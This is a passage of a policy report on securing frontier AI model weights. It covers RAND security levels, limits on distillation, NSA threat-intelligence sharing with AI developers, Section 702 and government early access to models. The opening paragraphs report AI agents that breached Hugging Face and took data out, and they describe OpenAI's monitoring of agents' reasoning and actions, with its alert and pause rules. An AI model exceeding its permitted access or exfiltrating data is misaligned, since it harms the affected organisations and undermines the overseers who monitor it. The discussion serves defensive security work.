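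Monitoring software also checks agents' reasoning and actions for signs of trouble, including attempts to take data out. The most serious alerts go to staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a similar change, so that a serious alert reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

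OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but an incident the company has already studied is easier to catch than a new one. Parts of the plan were still under development when OpenAI published it. Because the plan is mostly about containing agents, it gives little idea of how well the company could keep out a foreign intelligence service.

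### Cost and responsibility

RAND thinks companies will probably need help from the national security community to reach SL5. Standard products can't protect an internet-connected system from a determined, capable state, and some of the necessary changes, such as rethinking how data centres are built, could take years.

Even a company that could reach SL5 might not want to pay for it. Suppose, with invented figures, that better security cuts the chance of a theft by ten percentage points, and that a theft would cost the company $2 billion and the rest of the country another $10 billion. The protection is worth $1.2 billion to the country as a whole but only $200 million to the company. This gap is a good argument for the government to share the cost or set a minimum standard.

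The case for the expensive measures is weaker if they don't work, and experts disagreed about whether they do. Some told RAND that SL3 was enough against any attacker, while others said that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Public evidence can't settle the disagreement, because the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks known to the national security experts RAND interviewed had never become public, according to those experts.

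According to RAND, the most disputed measures at SL4 and SL5 were those that would hurt productivity, collaboration and culture. Some experts insisted that a company must cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others called that unnecessary or unworkable. Better interfaces would reduce this conflict, because researchers who can run experiments on a model through them seldom need to copy it.

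Strict security could also disproportionately affect foreign-born staff. SL5 calls for protection equivalent to that of the government's most sensitive secrets. If developers also copied the government's personnel rules, they would exclude many researchers, because US security clearances generally require citizenship. That would be a serious loss, and citizenship is a crude way to screen staff. Measures such as requiring a second approver work regardless of an employee's citizenship.

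Another objection is that locking up models concentrates control. When fewer people can examine a model, fewer can notice if its owner misuses it. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said in OpenAI's July statement that AI safety would be solved "in the open", with broad access to AI for every defender. His company depends on openly shared models, but it also used such models to investigate the intrusion. Still, a developer can let defenders and outside examiners use a model without giving them a copy.

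Companies should probably start with unreleased models, because isolating them would not inconvenience customers and they are worth the most to a thief. RAND found that serving customers at SL5 still required further research, but a company can isolate an unreleased model much sooner.

### Limiting distillation

Even perfect protection of the weights would not stop distillation. RAND's SL3 measures against distillation include a cap on each login's use of the model and monitoring that blocks suspicious requests.

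A cap on each account's use is weak on its own. In the campaigns that Anthropic described, 16 million exchanges spread over 24,000 accounts averaged about 670 per account, which may look like ordinary use. The developer has to work out which accounts belong together, for example from shared payment details or near-identical prompts. Internet addresses won't help much if the copiers use American servers, as Joyce said hackers do. Stricter identity checks would make new accounts more expensive to create, but they would also burden honest customers. Developers can also hide a model's detailed reasoning, so that copiers learn less from each answer, or sell their most capable models only to vetted customers, though this reduces their sales.

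## How the NSA shares threat intelligence with AI companies

RAND thinks AI developers will need several kinds of government help, including threat intelligence, the kind Joyce knows best. Threat intelligence is information about attackers, such as their targets, tools, servers and habits, that helps defenders find or stop them. The NSA exchanges it with private companies through its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. Joyce explained the Center's method at length in 2023 but did not apply it to AI developers. Other officials have presented most of the agency's public plans for AI developers.

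### The method Joyce described

At CSIS, Joyce began with the fact that private companies own and run most of the networks that foreign hackers attack. The NSA may know what the hackers are doing, but it's "no good if we know something, if we don't do something about it". The method has five steps:

1. The NSA learns about an attacker through signals intelligence, which it gathers from communications and electronic systems abroad.
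2. It removes whatever would reveal its source, until the rest is no longer classified.
3. One of its analysts works through the material with an analyst at the company.
4. The company searches its own network and reports back, often with details the NSA could never have seen.
5. The company often publishes what it found, and other firms add to it.

Joyce said the NSA used to pass what it knew through intermediaries. It changed its approach after realising that "what we know is not nearly as secret as how we know it". A hacker already knows the address of his own server, so the NSA gives away little by naming it, as long as it doesn't reveal how it found out.

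He gave a second reason at Fordham University in January 2024, saying that one or two people at a company might have a security clearance but the people who can fix the problem usually don't, according to Fordham Now. Classified briefings are still useful because companies see so much hostile activity that they often don't know what to focus on, and a briefing can explain why one piece of it matters.

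### A tip about one server

Suppose the NSA is reading a foreign hacking unit's internal chat and learns that the unit has rented an American server under a false name to attack an AI developer. The agency can share the server's address and the unit's habit of using stolen logins, but not the fact that it is reading the chat. An exact date could also expose the source if only three people knew about the server on its first day, so the NSA might give a range of dates instead.

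The developer's analyst searches the company's logs for the address. She has to check the dates, because cloud providers reassign addresses and last month's user may have been a legitimate customer. She finds one connection, to a researcher's account at 3 a.m. The account had requested access to a server that holds model weights and had connected from two other addresses the NSA didn't know about. The company closes the account, checks what left the network and sends the two addresses to the NSA. The NSA then finds the unit using one of them against a second developer.

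Much of the tip's value comes from helping the company's staff choose which alerts to investigate. Suppose monitoring raises 1,000 alerts a day, one of them real, and staff can investigate 50. If they choose at random, they have a 5% chance of finding the intruder. If only ten alerts involve the server named in the tip, they can check them all.

Publishing the server's address would let every other developer run the same search, but it would also prompt the hackers to move. They can replace a server more easily than they can change their habits, so a description of how the unit works stays useful for longer.

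Sharing threat intelligence works best against hacking. It would probably have done little to stop Linwei Ding, who used his own login and had no known spy service behind him. In distillation cases, the NSA might know which companies are behind a set of proxy accounts, but the AI developers hold most of the evidence.

### From one partner to the frontier developers

By the time Joyce spoke at CSIS, the Collaboration Center had grown from one partner company to 300 in a little over two years. In his letter in the NSA's (2023) annual review, he counted more than 750 partners, including some in government. The number passed 1,000 the next year, according to The Washington Times (2024), which described the partners as cybersecurity companies. These counts may not cover the same kinds of partners, but the growth is clear. Joyce cared more about reach than the number of partners, since one large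 firm might protect a billion devices against a Russian technique.

A security firm's ability to send a fix to all its customers matters less for protecting model weights, because only the developer can search the servers where it trains its models.

In September 2023 Nakasone announced an AI Security Center inside the Collaboration Center. Fortune reported that it followed an NSA study that identified protecting AI models from theft and sabotage as a major national security challenge. Matishak's *NSA is creating a hub for AI security, Nakasone says* quotes him as saying the center would help industry "understand the threats against their intellectual property". Clark's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency* (2023) also quotes him on the need to ensure that foreign actors "can't steal America's innovative AI capabilities". But much of the center's work would be for spy agencies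 and defence contractors that use AI, according to Axios' *NSA's new project takes aim at foreign AI hacks* (2023), and many of the threats had apparently not yet appeared.

Joyce's clearest known statement about the AI Security Center is in his letter for the 2023 review. He called it the agency's "new focal point" for applying what it learns from signals intelligence and for helping companies "understand, prevent, and mitigate" threats to AI. This extended his general method to AI, but he didn't mention stolen models.

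A year later the NSA planned to work closely with a few leading developers. Kristina Walter, who had taken over the Collaboration Center in June 2024, told The Washington Times that the agency would tell "those big frontier companies" what it knew about states targeting AI, but she would not name the companies. She said her team had not dealt with Nakasone in his role on OpenAI's board.

### Promises and warnings in 2026

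The White House's April memo on distillation included a plan to share intelligence about the campaigns and their tactics with American AI companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. The memo was a nonbinding policy statement, and The Next Web (2026) noted that its practical effect would depend on what followed. A bill the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the day before the memo would go further by requiring assessments of such attacks and a public list of those responsible, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026).

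The most visible result so far is the September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI. Because it is public, the accused companies can read it too. It was also slow, coming months after Anthropic's own accusation, though the agencies may have warned developers privately much earlier.

Its most useful proposal is that developers, cloud platforms and resellers compare their records, because someone who copies a model by splitting requests among five providers may look like an ordinary customer to each. The NSA would mainly help organise what the companies already know, rather than supply secrets.

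The AI Security Center has since become the Super Intelligence Security Center, in line with President Trump's rebranding of AI, which Croxton (2026) explains in *'Super Intelligence'*. According to the NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, the center is part of the Collaboration Center and defines security to include protecting models from theft. In October, the NSA (2026) announced that it had joined other agencies in issuing guidance on AI-related incidents.

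The NSA plans to reorganize, and it is unclear what will happen to the Collaboration Center. Matishak (2026) reported in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* that the agency's director told staff in September that the five centers would replace its directorates. They would cover China, cybersecurity, AI, combat support and global intelligence, and Matishak's sources expected them to be fully working by January 2027. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers* that the changes should begin in October. Their stated purpose is to get intelligence to battlefields sooner, which won't necessarily get it to companies sooner.

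### Slow tips and fast attackers

Joyce said in 2023 that preparing secrets for release was "still a pretty manual process" and that he wanted some intelligence to reach companies automatically. The NSA apparently had not finished this work by September 2026, when its cybersecurity chief said that AI would make tasks that take days or weeks "much faster" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*).

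Attackers have sped up too. Nakasone said that hackers took hours to spread from the first computer they entered in 2018, but only 29 minutes on average by 2025 (Otto, 2026, *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’*). A tip that takes a week to prepare takes about 350 times as long as that 2025 average.

A late tip can still help, because stealing a large model can take much longer than spreading through a network. Under the strict limits on outgoing data in the earlier example, a thief would have taken less than 5% of even a compressed file by the time a tip arrived a week later. Without limits, the thief would have finished within the first hour, and the tip would help only with the investigation. The NSA's help is therefore most useful to companies that have already done a lot to protect themselves.

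The method also requires enough staff, because it pairs analysts one to one. In March 2025 Joyce told the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party that cutting probationary government employees would have a devastating effect on cybersecurity and national security. Nakasone warned in October 2026 that 13.5% of the government's national security workforce could retire immediately.

### What the NSA can't make companies do

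Joyce said at CSIS that the NSA has "authority to know stuff" but not much authority to act. It depends on the FBI, Cyber Command, the Treasury and others to arrest, disrupt or sanction hackers. It also can't order a company to fix its products, and Joyce said one of his frustrations was that some companies had refused to fix serious flaws.

He described participation as "hundred percent voluntary" and thought most companies joined because it helped their business, which is a good reason to expect useful exchanges with them. But a developer that is careless about security, or afraid of what a search might find, can decline to join, and a partner that finds an intruder doesn't have to report it. Lohn's suggestion that AI companies be required to report breaches would help.

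The NSA also withholds some information. When the government discovers a software flaw, officials decide whether to have it fixed or keep it secret for use in spying and war. Joyce said they overwhelmingly choose to have flaws fixed but do keep some. An AI developer could therefore be relying on software with a flaw that the NSA knows about but hasn't disclosed.

### Section 702

Joyce said he could not do cybersecurity at its existing scale without Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Section 702 lets intelligence agencies require American communications and cloud providers to hand over the communications of foreigners believed to be abroad. Hackers often rent American servers and accounts, so these communications can be how the NSA first learns of an attack.

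Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026 because Congress did not act, CBS News reported in *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026). Collection continues under a one-year certification that a court approved in March. The Brennan Center, an advocacy group, calculates that the certification will last until 17 March 2027, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). As of mid-November, Congress had not decided whether to restore the law through the annual defence bill. Nakasone wrote in 2023 that any lapse would have "a blinding effect", but that claim has not been tested yet because collection continues under the certification.

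Collection under Section 702 also includes Americans' messages to foreign targets, which the FBI can search without a warrant. More than 25 civil society groups want the FBI to get a court order before searching these messages, and they oppose attaching the law's renewal to the defence bill. Baratta (2026) argues in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the law. Privacy advocates in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) similarly accuse two senior Democrats of ignoring the midterm voters.

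In the law's defence, these searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, by the FBI's count, though the 2025 total was higher than the year before. A warrant rule would probably do little harm to the sharing Joyce wants, because it would restrict searches for Americans but not collection on foreign hackers. The main harm would come if the rule also covered searches for an American company's name, because those searches could show that hackers had targeted the company. An exception for companies that consent would solve most of that problem.

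### The NSA as customer and gatekeeper

The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August 2026, "We want access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. This differs from the relationship Joyce described because the NSA is seeking the models themselves. An executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The NSA's director decides which models qualify. The order forbids a mandatory licensing system.

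There is a strong case for giving the NSA early access to AI models, since it can better judge which ones most need protecting if it has tried them. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for spy agencies not to get early access to models useful for hacking, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). But if access means running a copy on government machines, the weights could be stolen from there too.

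The civil-liberties worry is that a company holding many private conversations may find it harder to refuse the NSA's other requests if it works with the agency every day. Officials have offered several assurances. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a planned contract with Anthropic would bar use of its model on Americans' data. Kosiba said humans would always check that the agency's use of AI was legal. Walter said the Collaboration Center's partners played no part in offensive operations. She also rejected the idea that partnership made companies targets, saying hackers were already after them.

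Joyce's method is a better safeguard than any of these promises. He said that when companies search their own networks, the NSA doesn't need to "chase that data." The contract clause limits what the agency does with a model, but not what it might learn from the company that made it.

By December, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA of unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption, according to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. This is close to Joyce's original concern, although the officials feared the theft of research rather than a model.

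VandeHei also reported that the NSA sometimes delays models before their release, and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime". If he is right, the scheme is less voluntary than the June order suggests. It could also damage threat sharing, since a developer may hesitate to report a break-in to an agency that could hold up its next model. The government should at least publish the rules for delaying a model and keep the analysts who handle tips out of those decisions.

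### Whether sharing has prevented a theft

There appears to be no published measure of whether NSA intelligence has stopped anyone from stealing an AI model. The agency reports how many partners it has and how many devices they protect, which are measures of activity. In 2023 Joyce credited work with industry for exposing a flaw in Citrix servers that could have let hackers steal information from defence contractors. The Washington Times (2023) also reported that the Collaboration Center had helped stop a breach by Chinese government hackers. Neither account mentions an AI developer.

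Even honestly reported statistics on thefts would take a long time to show whether sharing works. Suppose five leading developers each face a 10% chance of theft a year and sharing halves that. Over ten years we'd expect two or three thefts instead of five, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and some thefts would go unnoticed. The NSA could more usefully publish how long its tips take to reach companies and how often companies find an intruder because of them, without naming any partners.
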